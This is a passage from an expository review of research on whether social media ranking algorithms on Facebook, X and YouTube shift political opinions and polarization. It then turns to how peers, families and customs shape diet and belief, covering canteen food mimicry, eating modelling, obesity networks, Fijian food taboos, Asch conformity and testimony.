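*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023), a companion experiment, first measured how common it is for users to be in echo chambers, where they hear mostly from people who agree with them. The median American user got about half of what they saw from friends, pages and groups that shared their political leaning, and 15% from sources that leaned the other way. Only a fifth of users got more than three quarters of their feed from like-minded sources. Political posts were a small part of the median user's feed, about 7%.

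In an experiment with 23,377 people, the researchers then moved all posts from like-minded sources lower in the feeds of a random group for three months. These posts fell from 54% to 36% of what the group saw, or from 143 a day to 92. Posts from the other side filled less than half of the gap, and posts from sources with no clear leaning filled the rest. The group also became more likely to click on, like or share the like-minded posts they still saw. The experiment had no measurable effect on any of eight measures of attitude, including affective polarization, extremity of views and belief in false claims.

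Nyhan and colleagues report the size of such effects in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people differ from one another. For men's height, one standard deviation is about seven centimetres. Seven of the eight estimates were within 0.03 standard deviations of zero, equivalent to about two millimetres of height. The researchers could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more, equivalent to about eight millimetres, on all eight.

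Two further experiments gave similar results. Removing reshared posts from Facebook feeds for three months did not change political attitudes, but it reduced people's knowledge of the news. *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* reports that, in an experiment with nearly 63,000 people, removing political ads for six weeks before the election had no detectable effect on polarization, turnout or opinions of the candidates.

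The researchers acknowledged that these experiments had limits. Three months may be too short. People with a chronological feed still saw posts from friends whose own feeds were algorithmic. Most participants had used Facebook for years, so any effect it had on them when they joined had already happened. For ethical reasons, Nyhan and colleagues tested only a reduction in like-minded posts, and they warn that an increase might polarize people more than a reduction would depolarize them.

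### What Meta changed during the study

Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, point out a problem with the comparison group in the experiment by Guess and colleagues. Around the election, Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to Facebook's feed to reduce the spread of false claims about voter fraud. These changes overlapped with the experiment, but the paper by Guess and colleagues did not report them. The experiment therefore compared the chronological feed with an algorithm that Meta had adjusted to limit misinformation more than usual.

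Guess and colleagues found that the algorithmic feed contained 40.9% less untrustworthy content than the chronological one. Using separate data on links to news sites, Bagchi and colleagues estimated that the share of views going to untrustworthy news on Facebook fell by about 24% in a period that overlapped with the experiment. If the emergency changes caused all of this drop and did not affect the chronological feed, Facebook's ordinary algorithm would have shown only about 22% less untrustworthy content than the chronological feed, roughly half the reported difference. This calculation is rough because the two teams defined untrustworthy content differently and the dates do not match exactly.

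The original researchers agreed in their reply that readers should not apply their results to algorithms outside the study period, as Courthouse News reports. Meta told the editor of *Science* that it had been open about the emergency measures. Michael Wagner, the project's independent observer, said that Facebook had announced the changes publicly but that the researchers had not discussed them much.

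The criticism most weakens the claim that Facebook's algorithm normally protects people from misinformation. Its implications for people's attitudes are less clear. A more typical algorithm might have had political effects that the cautious one did not, but Bagchi and colleagues measured what people saw, so their data can't show whether it would have changed anyone's mind.

### Switching X's algorithm on and off

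Gauthier and colleagues ran their experiment on X without the company's help. In 2023, users could choose between a chronological "Following" tab and the algorithmic "For you" tab. The polling company YouGov recruited American users who were on X at least several times a month. At the start, 76% of them used the algorithmic feed and 24% the chronological one. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. The final survey was completed by 4,965 people.

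This design contains two experiments. One measures the effect of switching the algorithm on for people who began on the chronological feed, and the other measures the effect of switching it off for people who began on the algorithmic feed. The Meta researchers had tested the second. The table gives the raw results, in per cent, for three of the outcomes.

| Feed before → feed during the experiment | Prioritised issues important to Republicans | Considered the Trump investigations unacceptable | Unfavourable to Zelensky |
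|---|---|---|---|
| Chronological → chronological | 37.8 | 19.6 | 33.4 |
| Chronological → algorithmic | 42.5 | 25.2 | 40.9 |
| Algorithmic → algorithmic | 43.3 | 23.4 | 41.0 |
| Algorithmic → chronological | 44.3 | 22.4 | 40.2 |

Switching the algorithm on moved all three outcomes in a conservative direction. Users were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues such as inflation, immigration and crime, and 5.5 points more likely to consider the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. They were also 7.4 points less likely to have a positive view of the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelensky. The 95% confidence intervals are wide, ranging from 0.7 to 8.7 points for the effect on priorities and from 1.8 to 13 points for the effect on views of Zelensky. An index combining all the questions on policy and current news, used to reduce the risk of a chance finding,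 shifted by 0.12 standard deviations.

Switching the algorithm off changed none of these opinions significantly. Switching it on or off also did not affect which party people identified with or their affective polarization (dislike of the other party). The X and Meta results therefore agree more than they first seem to, since both found that turning off an algorithmic feed had no detectable political effect and that affective polarization did not change. The University of St.Gallen, where one of the researchers works, suggests that opinions on current issues may shift within weeks while political identities take much longer.

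### Following and keeping

Gauthier and colleagues suggest that whom people follow explains why switching an algorithm on changes opinions but switching it off does not change them back. Suppose Ruth moves from the chronological to the algorithmic feed, sees a post by a stranger who eats only meat, finds him entertaining and follows him. If she returns to the chronological feed a month later, she will still see his posts because she follows him.

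To test this idea, the researchers collected the first 100 posts that some participants would see in each feed. Posts in the algorithmic feed had nearly five times as many likes on average as those in the chronological feed. The share of posts from news organisations fell from 27% in the chronological feed to 11% in the algorithmic one, while the share from political activists rose from 22% to 27%. The algorithm promoted both liberal and conservative posts, but it promoted conservative ones more.

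People who switched to this algorithmic feed were more likely to follow conservative accounts, especially conservative activists. On the chronological feed, the share of posts from conservative accounts would be nine percentage points (60%) higher for them than for people who had never switched. People who switched the algorithm off hardly changed which accounts they followed.

This could explain the Meta results. Facebook's users in 2020 had used an algorithmic feed for years, so whatever it had led them to follow would stay in their feeds after the researchers turned the algorithm off. The table is consistent with this explanation. After seven weeks, people who had just switched to X's algorithm gave much the same answers as people who had been using it all along, and only those who stayed on the chronological feed answered differently. But people had chosen their original feeds themselves,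 so the groups may have differed for other reasons.

The explanation has some weak points. The figures on followed accounts come from people who shared their X username, and only 556 of them began on the chronological feed. Both opinions and followed accounts changed, but the data don't show that one change caused the other. The mechanism also fits X better than Facebook. Nyhan and colleagues note that in 2020 social media feeds usually showed posts from accounts people already followed, which gave algorithms fewer chances to show them new accounts.

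### How far the X result can be trusted

The finding that the algorithm changes opinions comes from the 1,206 people who began on the chronological feed. They had rejected X's default, were older, whiter and better educated than the other participants, and used X more for news. Gauthier and colleagues reweighted the data so that the two groups matched demographically, and the effects of switching the algorithm on and off still differed. They could not adjust for unmeasured traits. For example, people who want control over their feeds may choose the chronological tab and also react differently when they lose it.

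The shift seems to have come from Republicans and Independents, though the sample was too small to confirm this. Democrats' opinions barely moved, even though the conservative share of political posts rose for them too, from 5.4% to 9.3%. If the pattern is real, it would mean that X's algorithm strengthened leanings people already had.

The experiment also covers only one platform, X, in one summer. It took place after Elon Musk bought X and about a year before he endorsed Trump. X can change its algorithm at any time, and another owner's algorithm might push opinion in a different direction or have no effect. The result therefore shows that a commercial feed can shift political opinions, but it is much weaker evidence of how often this happens.

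### Moving the hostile posts

A chronological feed differs from an algorithmic one in many ways at once. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024; published in *Science* in 2025) describes an experiment that changed only one kind of content in the feed. A browser extension intercepted each participant's "For You" feed on X and sent it to a language model. The model gave every political post one point for each of eight features, such as hostility towards the other party, support for political violence and opposition to bipartisanship. Posts with at least four points counted as hostile.

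The experiment ran for ten days in the summer of 2024, and the extension left feeds unchanged for the first three. It then moved hostile posts far down the feed for one group of users, which cut the number they saw by 91%. For another group, it added hostile posts that agreed with the user's politics, which raised the number by 23%. Each group had its own control group, and 1,256 people completed the study.

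Participants rated their feelings towards the other party on a feeling thermometer from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Seeing fewer hostile posts raised ratings by 2.11 degrees, and seeing more lowered them by 2.48. Both confidence intervals come close to zero, so the true effects could be very small. The researchers found no sign that Democrats and Republicans reacted differently. Hostile posts also made people angrier and sadder while scrolling, but that effect was gone by the final survey.

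In these results, removing content had about as much effect as adding it, whereas Gauthier and colleagues found an asymmetry. The studies' different designs may explain this. People who switch off X's algorithm still see hostile posts from accounts they follow, but Piccardi's extension moved such posts down the feed whoever wrote them. If so, the effect depends on which posts people see, and a chronological feed is a poor way to get rid of the most hostile ones.

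The participants used X every day in a web browser, and the researchers excluded anyone whose feed contained very little politics. A typical user, who looks at X on a phone and sees less political content, might react less. The researchers ran the last survey the day after the experiment ended, so they didn't measure whether the change lasted.

### Five alternative feeds for six months

The Prosocial Ranking Challenge, a competition in which researchers proposed new ranking algorithms, used the same technique for much longer. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) report testing three winning entries and two designs of their own with 9,386 users of Facebook, X and Reddit between September 2024 and February 2025. One design promoted posts with qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning. A second also pushed down insults and moral outrage. The others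 replaced some political posts with ones that challenge stereotypes about the two parties or that both sides would probably value, or added news from 95 reliable outlets with a range of political views.

Taken together, the five feeds reduced an index of affective polarization by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's feelings towards their own party and the other one shrank by about 1.5 degrees, partly because they felt less warmly towards their own. The feed that added news and the feed that ranked insults and outrage lower each had a significant effect. The estimated effects of the other three were in the same direction.

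The researchers found no significant effect on most other outcomes, including news knowledge, well-being, empathy with the other side and support for political violence. Even participants whose feeds contained extra news did not know more about the news. Participants also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms. Time spent fell on Facebook and Reddit but rose on X by about 19 seconds a day, which suggests that a less divisive feed need not reduce the time people spend on a platform.

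The polarization result deserves some caution, because the effect was small and the team tested ten main outcomes. Only 9,386 of the 17,095 people who installed the extension met the conditions for the analysis, and the last survey had 3,739 responses. But a ten-day study and a six-month study both found that a less hostile feed slightly reduces dislike of the other party. The effect may be larger in practice, because the extension worked only on desktop computers and most people use social media on their phones.

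The results of both studies are compatible with the Meta experiments, which did not reduce polarization. In a post on its website, *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, the Prosocial Ranking Challenge team argues that Meta's researchers tested different algorithms. Showing posts in chronological order, or showing fewer from the user's own side, does not select for posts that make opponents look reasonable. Milli and colleagues also found, in a survey of Twitter users, that tweets chosen by the engagement-based algorithm left people feeling better about their own side and worse about the other than recent tweets from accounts they followed did. But these were reactions to single tweets, and don't show a lasting change.

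### The debate about filter bubbles

A filter bubble is a feed that a recommender has narrowed to what a user already likes or believes. An echo chamber can arise without a recommender, from people's own choice of friends. The two are hard to separate in practice. In the Meta experiment, Facebook's chronological feed reduced the share of posts from like-minded sources only from 53.7% to 48.1%. Most of the like-minded content was due to the friends, pages and groups that people had chosen, although Facebook may have suggested some of those.

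On X, the algorithm narrowed feeds in some respects and widened them in others. It showed both Democrats and Republicans more activists from their own side, but it also showed Democrats a larger share of conservative posts than a chronological feed would have.

YouTube has attracted the most attention because people fear that it leads viewers step by step towards extreme videos. Many researchers have audited its recommender by recording what it suggests, but their results disagree, according to *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024). One audit found a filter bubble that was strongest for right-leaning users. Another, by Ledwich and Zaitsev, covered 800 political channels and found that the algorithm favoured mainstream and politically neutral videos over radical ones. YouTube changes its software often, so both may have been right when the researchers collected their data.

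Audits record what algorithms suggest, but not how the suggestions affect viewers' beliefs. In 2025, Naijia Liu, Dean Knox and colleagues published four experiments that tested this, with nearly 9,000 participants. They built a site that resembled YouTube, with real YouTube videos, and gave some participants balanced political recommendations and others slanted ones. The slanted recommendations had little effect on opinions about policy. But participants used the site only briefly, so the experiments can't rule out the slow drift that critics fear most. The site was also new to them, so they had no subscriptions or habits to build on.

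The evidence is thus weak for the popular claim that recommenders seal ordinary users in bubbles and radicalise them, but harm to a minority remains possible. About a fifth of Facebook's 231 million monthly American users, or 48 million people, had feeds in which more than three quarters of the content came from like-minded sources. Nyhan and colleagues call for more research on this group.

### Are people hard to persuade?

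The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier offers a general explanation for results like Meta's in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020). He argues that people are much less gullible than those who fear propaganda assume. People compare a message with what they already believe and consider whether they trust its source. Mass persuasion therefore mostly succeeds when its message matches what people were already inclined to think.

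Much of the evidence fits Mercier's view. Neither removing political ads nor removing a third of like-minded posts made a detectable difference. Nyhan and colleagues suggest that persuasion is difficult, especially during a heated election campaign, and that Facebook is only one source of information among many. Even the X experiment partly fits. The algorithm seems to have shifted the views of people who were already open to conservative messages, but had little effect on Democrats and did not change party affiliation on average.

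But Mercier's argument is mainly about how people respond to the messages they receive. A recommender selects which messages and sources they see, and the X results suggest that people go on to follow some of those sources. If people trust an account because they have followed it for months, the vigilance Mercier describes may do little to protect them from an imbalance in what it posts. Someone who is hard to persuade with any single post can still change their opinions after seeing a different selection of posts for two months.

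People may also fail to notice that their feed has changed. In Piccardi's experiment, 74% of participants said the extension had no impact on their experience. None of the posts were fake, and most people have no way of knowing how their feed would otherwise look, so this does not mean that participants were fooled. But they could hardly have corrected for a change they had not noticed.

### Beliefs about food and health

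None of these feed experiments asked people what they believe about food or health. The videos Ruth watches may have led her to think that seed oils are poisonous or that breakfast is unnecessary, but the political experiments can't show how likely that is.

Recommendation algorithms may affect beliefs about food more than political beliefs, because few people have a lifelong loyalty to an opinion about seed oils, and the X results suggest that opinions about particular topics move more easily than party loyalties. The effect may also be smaller, because Ruth can test some claims about food on herself, which she can't do with claims about Ukraine. If she skips breakfast because she saw a video recommending it for energy, she may notice by eleven o'clock that she doesn't have more.

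The evidence on factual knowledge is mixed. Facebook users who stopped seeing reshared posts knew less about the news, while users who got extra news from the Prosocial Ranking Challenge knew no more. The experiments on diet videos described earlier measured body image and attitudes to thinness after a few minutes of viewing, so they don't show whether months of recommendations change what someone believes about nutrition. Researchers could test this by using a browser extension to add or remove diet videos at random, then asking viewers about specific claims.

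### What the sizes mean

The table gives the main results in standard deviations so that answers to different questions can be compared. For opinions, positive figures mean a conservative shift.

| Experiment | Change to the feed | Outcome | Effect in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nyhan and colleagues | Fewer like-minded posts on Facebook, three months | Eight measures of political attitude | Seven within ±0.03; none significant |
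| Gauthier and colleagues | X's algorithm switched on, seven weeks | Opinions on policy and current news | +0.12 |
| Gauthier and colleagues | X's algorithm switched off, seven weeks | Opinions on policy and current news | +0.02, not significant |
| Gauthier and colleagues | X's algorithm switched on, seven weeks | Partisanship and affective polarization | 0.00, not significant |
| Stray and colleagues | Five alternative feeds, six months | Affective polarization | −0.027 |

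These effects are small. If the opinions of chronological users in the X experiment follow a bell curve, a shift of 0.12 standard deviations would move the median user from the 50th percentile to about the 55th, ranked from most liberal to most conservative. The effect in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge would move the median user by about one percentile.

The effects look larger when compared with the usual pace of political change. Stray and colleagues estimate that affective polarization in the United States has grown by about 0.6 degrees a year over the last four decades, so their reduction of 1.5 degrees would undo about two and a half years of growth. This comparison makes the result look somewhat better than it is, because nobody has shown that the effect would outlast the new feed. One-off exercises such as conversations and quizzes reduce polarization by 5.4 degrees on average, but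 the benefit wears off, whereas a platform could keep a better feed running indefinitely.

A small average effect can also matter a great deal when it applies to many people. If a platform switched on an algorithm like X's for a million users who resembled those in the experiment, about 74,000 fewer would have a positive view of Zelensky, which could affect public support for sending weapons to Ukraine. The other 926,000 would, on balance, give the same answer as before. The result can therefore concern a legislator but be of little use to someone who wants to know whether her own opinions have changed.

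Changing the feed for everybody could have a larger effect than these experiments suggest, because each experiment altered the feeds of only a tiny fraction of users. If a company changed its algorithm for all its users, politicians, journalists and influencers would have a reason to post differently, and people would also see different posts from their friends. The effect could also be smaller, since Gauthier and colleagues studied active users, who see more of their feeds than occasional users do.

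An average also doesn't show how the change is spread. A shift of 0.12 standard deviations could mean that everyone moved slightly, or that most people didn't move and a few moved a lot. The apparent difference between Democrats and other users suggests that the shift was uneven, but the researchers would need a much larger sample to identify who changed. So Ruth can't tell from the average whether the feed has changed her mind.

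## How far do families, peers and customs shape diet and belief?

The continuity reply depends on the factual claim that families, friends and customs have always shaped what people eat and believe. Few people deny this in general, but the size of the influence is hard to measure. Friends resemble each other partly because similar people become friends (homophily), and partly because they live in the same places and see the same menus. If Ruth and her best friend both eat a lot of fast food, Ruth may have picked up the habit from her friend, or they may have met at a burger bar where both already ate. Researchers can't assign people to parents or best friends at random, so much of the evidence comes from observation.

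### A checkout queue in Lausanne

*Food choice mimicry on a large university campus* (Gligorić, Chiolero and colleagues, 2024) tests whether people buying food copy the person ahead of them in the queue. It uses 18 million purchases that students and staff at EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, made with their badges from 2010 to 2018.

The researchers looked for occasions when one person paid directly after another and both bought a meal or a hot drink. They then tested whether the second person was more likely to add an extra, such as a dessert or a condiment, if the first had just bought one. They included only pairs who had paid one after the other at least ten times. Many of these pairs were probably friends or colleagues, though the data don't show who knew whom.

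Both people may buy cake because it looks good that day, so a simple comparison would mislead. The researchers therefore matched each occasion on which the person ahead bought the item with one on which the same person did not. Both occasions were in the same shop at the same time of day, with the item on sale and about equally popular. This produced 48,493 pairs.

| When did the person behind buy the item? | Matched pairs | Share |
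|---|---|---|
| On neither occasion | 28,111 | 58.0% |
| Only when the person ahead had bought it | 12,119 | 25.0% |
| Only when the person ahead had not bought it | 5,221 | 10.8% |
| On both occasions | 3,042 | 6.3% |

If people ignored the person ahead, the two middle rows would be about equal, but they differ by 6,898 pairs, or 14.22% of the total. This is the gap between how often people bought the item when the person ahead had bought it (31.3%) and when that person had not (17.0%). The gap was largest for condiments, at 24 percentage points, and smallest for soft drinks at lunch, at 10. For the separate choice between a vegetarian and a meat meal, it was 32 points. Students copied more than staff.

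The researchers then repeated the calculation on the same data, replacing the person directly ahead with a random person from the same queue. The gap fell to 1.07 points, so the weather, the menu and the mood of the canteen can't explain most of the original gap.

The design can't rule out that friends decide together. Suppose Ruth's colleague Tom usually skips dessert but has one when he lunches with Ruth, because she always has one. The matching holds Tom constant but not the person behind him, so the analysis could count Ruth's dessert as copied from Tom. The random-person check doesn't solve this, because friends who have agreed on dessert stand next to each other, unlike strangers. Gligorić and colleagues argue that agreement can't explain the whole effect, because the order in which the two people queue makes a difference. They also found a stronger effect when less time passed between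 the two payments, which fits people copying what they have just seen. But friends who lunch together probably also pay closer together.

The researchers calculated how strong a hidden factor would have to be to make each result statistically insignificant. For condiments at lunch, it would have to make the odds that the person ahead bought the item about seven times as high on one of the two matched occasions as on the other. For pastries at breakfast, 1.43 times as high would be enough. The condiment result is therefore hard to dismiss, but seeing someone take ketchup may just remind people that they want some.

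### A new lunch companion

People may copy a companion's dessert at the till without changing their habits. *Formation of Social Ties Influences Food Choice* (Gligorić, White and colleagues, 2021) used the same badge records to study people who began eating with a regular partner after six months without one. Some of the new partners had healthy habits and some did not. Nutrition specialists rated each product on sale as healthy (+1), unhealthy (−1) or unclassifiable (0), and each person's healthiness score was the average of these ratings.

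The researchers found 415 pairs of people who had bought similar food in the same favourite shop and had started eating with a partner in the same month. In each pair, one person's partner ate healthily and the other's did not. The researchers calculated how much each person's score changed from the six months before they started eating with their partner to the six months after, then subtracted one person's change from the other's. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes any trend that affects both people, such as a rise in snacking before exams.

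People with healthy-eating partners gained 0.051 more than their counterparts on the scale from −1 to 1 (95% confidence interval 0.021 to 0.076). Over six months, they bought about six more healthy items. They also bought an estimated one fewer unhealthy item, but the confidence interval included zero. The largest increases were about four coffees and two lunch meals, a small change in diet.

People's own past purchases predicted their later scores more than three times as strongly as their partners' did. Past purchases also predicted fairly well whether someone would pair up with a healthy or an unhealthy eater, so homophily, the tendency to pair up with similar people, was a serious problem before the matching, and the matching may not have fully removed it. If an unmeasured trait, such as a recent resolution to eat better, raised the chance of choosing the healthy partner from 50% to a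 little over 54%, the result could lose its statistical significance.

### Cookies in the laboratory

Laboratory experiments avoid homophily because the researchers choose the companion. In the 1970s, Richard Nisbett and Michael Storms invited people to taste crackers beside a helper who posed as another participant and ate a set number of crackers. *Social Modeling and Eating Behavior* (Suwalska and Bogdański, 2021) reports that participants ate more than people who were alone if the helper ate a lot, and less if the helper ate little. Many later experiments have found the same tendency to match a companion's intake, which psychologists call modelling, and one found it even among people who had not eaten for 24 hours.

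Other people can influence how much someone eats without being in the room. In *Social Models Provide a Norm of Appropriate Food Intake for Young Women*, Vartanian, Sokol and colleagues (2013) asked female students in Australia to taste small cookies, and left in view an invented list of how many earlier participants had eaten. In the second of three experiments, women who saw a list averaging four cookies ate 7.7, and women who saw one averaging 14 ate 10.3. Those who saw no list ate 9.6, which was not significantly different from the high group. Vartanian and colleagues conclude that seeing others eat little reduces intake more than seeing others eat a lot increases it. Women who saw the low list also thought it appropriate to eat fewer cookies, and this difference statistically accounted for the effect on how much they ate.

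Vartanian and colleagues also asked participants in the first experiment how much different factors had influenced them. They rated the taste of the cookies at 5.6 out of 7 and their own hunger at 5.4, but the amount other people ate at only 2.8. Those who reported more social influence were no more affected by the list than those who reported less. This suggests that people are poor judges of how far others affect them, though with 71 participants the test could easily have missed a modest relationship. The participants did have some awareness, since women who had seen a list rated other people's influence at about 3.4, twice as high as women who had not.

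People do not copy others' eating in every setting. Suwalska and Bogdański describe an experiment in which people did not match others' intake of unappetising food, and another in which only hungry men copied a male companion. Most participants in this research have been young women, so the results may not apply as strongly to others. Liu and Higgs (2019), in *Social Modeling of Food Intake*, found that British students ate more cookies when shown a list of people who had eaten a lot, which Vartanian's team had not found. A similar list led students to eat more vegetables. The effect did not depend on how strongly the students identified with their university, where the people on the list supposedly studied.

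In experiments, people tended to copy someone on film who was eating the same snack in a similar situation, but they did not in two studies where the person on film was in a different room doing something else. A clip of a cook with a plate of cheese fries may therefore affect Ruth less than a friend eating fries beside her, but none of these experiments compared people on film with people who were present.

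### Does obesity spread between friends?

In 2007, Nicholas Christakis and James Fowler reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that a person's chance of becoming obese rose by 57% if a friend became obese in the same period. They used decades of records from the Framingham Heart Study, which has followed residents of a Massachusetts town since 1948. Newspapers around the world reported that obesity was contagious.

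Their statistical model predicted whether a person was obese at a given medical examination from whether that person and the friend had been obese at the previous examination, and whether the friend was obese at the current one. They included the friend's earlier weight to deal with homophily. This accounts for people who became friends when both were already heavy, but not for people who became friends because they both loved eating out and gained weight later, or for a new fast food restaurant that opens near both their homes.

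The mathematician Russell Lyons objects in *The Spread of Evidence-Poor Medicine* (2010) that Christakis and Fowler inferred the contagion of weight gain indirectly, by ruling out shared surroundings and homophily (people's tendency to befriend those like themselves), and only speculated about how it would work. Their main reason for ruling out homophily was that people's weight seemed to be affected more by friends they had named than by people who had named them. Lyons replies that the difference was not statistically significant.

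Cohen-Cole and Fletcher (2008), in *Detecting implausible social network effects in acne, height, and headaches*, tested standard models of social network effects on traits that friends are unlikely to catch from each other. In samples of between 4,300 and 5,400 American adolescents, having a friend with acne was associated with 62% higher odds of acne, and having a friend with headaches with 47% higher odds of headaches. A friend's height also predicted a person's own height. All three associations shrank and became statistically insignificant when the researchers adjusted for the adolescents' environment.

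Only the result for height was clear before the adjustment. The intervals for acne (0.91 to 2.89) and headaches (0.93 to 2.33) both include an odds ratio of 1, which would mean no effect, so the common summary of this result, that the method finds contagion everywhere, is a little too strong. But height is the most telling case, because having tall friends doesn't make anyone taller. In *Are your friends making you fat?* (Yale Daily News, 2009), Christakis conceded that homophily and shared surroundings contribute to the clustering of obesity, but maintained that the analysis had accounted for them.

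The biostatistician Betsy Ogburn raises a different problem in *Social network dependence and the replication crisis* (2022). Standard methods treat each person as an independent observation, but people in a network are not independent. Ogburn argues that ignoring this dependence makes researchers too confident in their estimates and can create associations where there is no real effect. Ogburn found striking signs of it in published Framingham papers.

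A later analysis supports contagion but has some of the same weaknesses. *Infectious Disease Modeling of Social Contagion in Networks* reports that Framingham residents were more likely to become obese the more obese contacts they had, while their chance of returning to a lower weight did not depend on their contacts. But the study usually recorded only one friend per person, and shared surroundings could produce the same pattern. Friends may well influence each other's weight, as the experiments on eating suggest, but the Framingham data can't show how much.

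### Taboos that protect and taboos that don't

Custom can affect people's diets even when they don't see what their companions eat. Henrich and Henrich (2010), in *The evolution of cultural adaptations*, studied food taboos in three villages on Yasawa Island in Fiji, where reef fish are the main source of protein. Some large fish there carry ciguatera toxins. Tiny organisms that live on seaweed produce these toxins, which build up along the food chain. The illness can last for weeks, and the toxins can harm a foetus and pass into breast milk. In a random sample of adults, 58% had had fish poisoning at least once.

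Over 87% of the women interviewed said pregnant women must not eat moray eel, barracuda, rock cod, shark or sea turtle. These are the more dangerous foods on the researchers' list of 17, and most women did not regard the safe ones as taboo. The women's yearly chance of fish poisoning was 7% in ordinary adult life, 4.3% during pregnancy and 2.7% while breastfeeding.

Henrich and Henrich caution that these figures don't prove that the taboos caused the fall, since women may change their behaviour in other ways during pregnancy. Almost all the women followed the taboos, so there was no group of non-followers for comparison. Their memories of past poisonings may also be inaccurate. However, women reported craving fish while breastfeeding, which makes it less likely that they simply ate less of it.

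The villagers could hardly have worked out the rule for themselves, because people can't detect toxic fish without laboratory tests, and most fish of these species carry too little poison to make anyone ill. Fewer than 5% of the women mentioned learning about the taboos from direct experience. Most had learned them from mothers, grandmothers or mothers-in-law, and almost a quarter from respected older women known as *yalewa vuku*, or wise women. In a later book, *The Secret of Our Success*, Joseph Henrich writes that many women found it odd to be asked for a reason. Some of the others said that eating shark would give the baby rough skin. The taboo seems to have contained useful knowledge that the women could not have explained.

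Custom can also be wrong. Even on Yasawa, about a fifth of the women avoided pork during pregnancy, and some avoided freshwater eels, which are harmless but look like morays. In the Komodo district of Indonesia, mothers kept fish from infants and young children because they believed it caused allergies or stomach upsets. *Dietary diversity and fish consumption of mothers and their children* reports that in the wet season 32% of mothers ate fish when their child did not. Mothers passed the taboos on to their daughters, and a woman who broke them was said to be disobeying her mother, though people accepted that the choice was ultimately hers. The study did not measure whether the children became ill or grew less, but they missed one of the most nutritious foods available to them.

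Similar rules exist elsewhere. Pregnant women in part of South Africa avoid foods such as fish, potatoes and peaches, but *Food Taboos and Cultural Beliefs Influence Food Choice and Dietary Preferences* finds no established link between these foods and the harm the women fear. Some of the women believed they had seen that harm in local children. In rural Cambodia, according to *Restricting diet for perceived health benefit*, women gave the mother's health as the reason for 69% of the food avoidances around birth that they described, and tradition for only 4%. So people who follow a custom may have reasons for it, though those reasons may be mistaken. A young mother in Komodo has much the same reason to trust the rule as one on Yasawa, which is that her mother and other experienced women follow it.

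### Inheriting a party or a faith

Parents also pass on beliefs. In 1965, the political scientists M. Kent Jennings and Richard Niemi interviewed American high school seniors and, separately, their parents. The correlation between parents' and children's party allegiance was 0.47, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The correlations were weaker for opinions on particular issues. Children thus seem to inherit party allegiance more reliably than they inherit opinions on issues. Similarly, in the experiments on feeds, opinions on current issues moved while party identity did not.

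More recent figures are similar. In a 2019 Pew Research Center survey, around eight in ten Protestant and Catholic parents of American teenagers had a child who reported the same religion. More than eight in ten parents who favoured one of the two main parties had a teenager who favoured the same one. Some of this agreement would occur by chance, since two Americans picked at random from those who favour a party would agree about half the time. The teenagers also still lived at home, and beliefs can change later. In another Pew survey, about a third of American adults had a different religious identity from the one they grew up with.

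Parents and children could agree because of shared genes as well as upbringing. John Alford, Carolyn Funk and John Hibbing examined this in 2005 by comparing identical twins, who share almost all their genes, with fraternal twins, who share about half of the genes that vary between people. If genes matter for a trait, identical twins should be more alike in it. They found that genes mattered considerably for political attitudes but much less for party allegiance, which seemed to depend more on upbringing. Twin studies assume that identical twins are not treated more alike than fraternal twins, and critics doubt this. Still, party allegiance is among the clearest examples of a belief that families hand down.

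### Agreeing with a wrong answer

In the 1950s, the psychologist Solomon Asch asked groups of people to say aloud which of three lines was the same length as a fourth. All but one member of each group were working with Asch, and on some trials they all gave the same wrong answer. The real participants, who answered near the end, went along with them on 36.8% of those trials.

In *The power of social influence*, Franzen and Mader (2023) repeated the experiment in Bern with 202 valid participants and five confederates per group. When the confederates answered correctly, almost nobody made a mistake. When they answered wrongly, participants gave the same wrong answer 33% of the time. In a second group, which earned one Swiss franc for each correct answer, the rate was 25%. An earlier meta-analysis of 44 close replications also found an average of 25%.

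The same figures show a good deal of independence. *Manufacturing Pessimism* points out that about 68% of the answers in Asch's critical trials went against the group, although textbooks usually present the experiment as a story about conformity. About three quarters of the participants gave in at least once, and the rest never did.

Franzen and Mader then asked their participants yes-or-no questions about Swiss politics, after the confederates had all given the same answer. When the confederates wanted trade unions to have more power, 72% of participants agreed, and when the confederates were against it, 29% were in favour. The average difference across five questions was 38 percentage points. The researchers note that this is close to the error rate for the lines, but the 38 points are the difference between answers given under pressure in opposite directions. No participants answered the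 political questions without pressure, and the effect in a single direction would usually be smaller.

Participants may also have said what was easiest in front of strangers while keeping their own opinion, and the questions were mild ones that many had perhaps never considered. Daniel Mallinson and Peter Hatemi came closer to testing real persuasion in *The effects of information and social conformity on opinion change*, where people discussed a local political issue face to face for 30 to 45 minutes. Afterwards, 38% had changed their opinion, compared with 8% of those who had only read information that contradicted their view. The study had only 58 participants, so both figures are rough.

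### Taking other people's word

Franzen and Mader also review an experiment by Robert Baron and colleagues in which people identified suspects alongside confederates who gave wrong answers. A cash prize for accuracy roughly halved conformity when the task was easy but increased it when the task was hard. The samples were small, but the pattern makes sense. Someone who badly wants the right answer and can't find it alone has good reason to consult other people, so it would be unfair to call this weakness.

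Most beliefs depend on others in this way. Ruth knows her date of birth, the capital of Mongolia and the existence of vitamins only because people told her. Philosophers call such evidence testimony, whether it comes from a witness, a textbook or a grandmother. David Hume held that people are entitled to trust testimony because experience has taught them that it is usually true. Thomas Reid, another philosopher of the Scottish Enlightenment, thought that trust comes before such experience, since children believe what they hear long before they can check it.

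In *Testimony* (1992), C. A. J. Coady argues that Hume's account fails. Nobody has personally compared more than a tiny fraction of reports with the facts, and if "experience" includes other people's observations, it already relies on their testimony. A defender of Hume could reply that a person needs only a sample, and that adults do learn which sources are unreliable. Either way, a person who refused all testimony would know very little, so depending on others can't by itself make a belief faulty. It matters more whether the source is reliable and whether the believer would notice if it were not.

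### Can peers and algorithms be compared?

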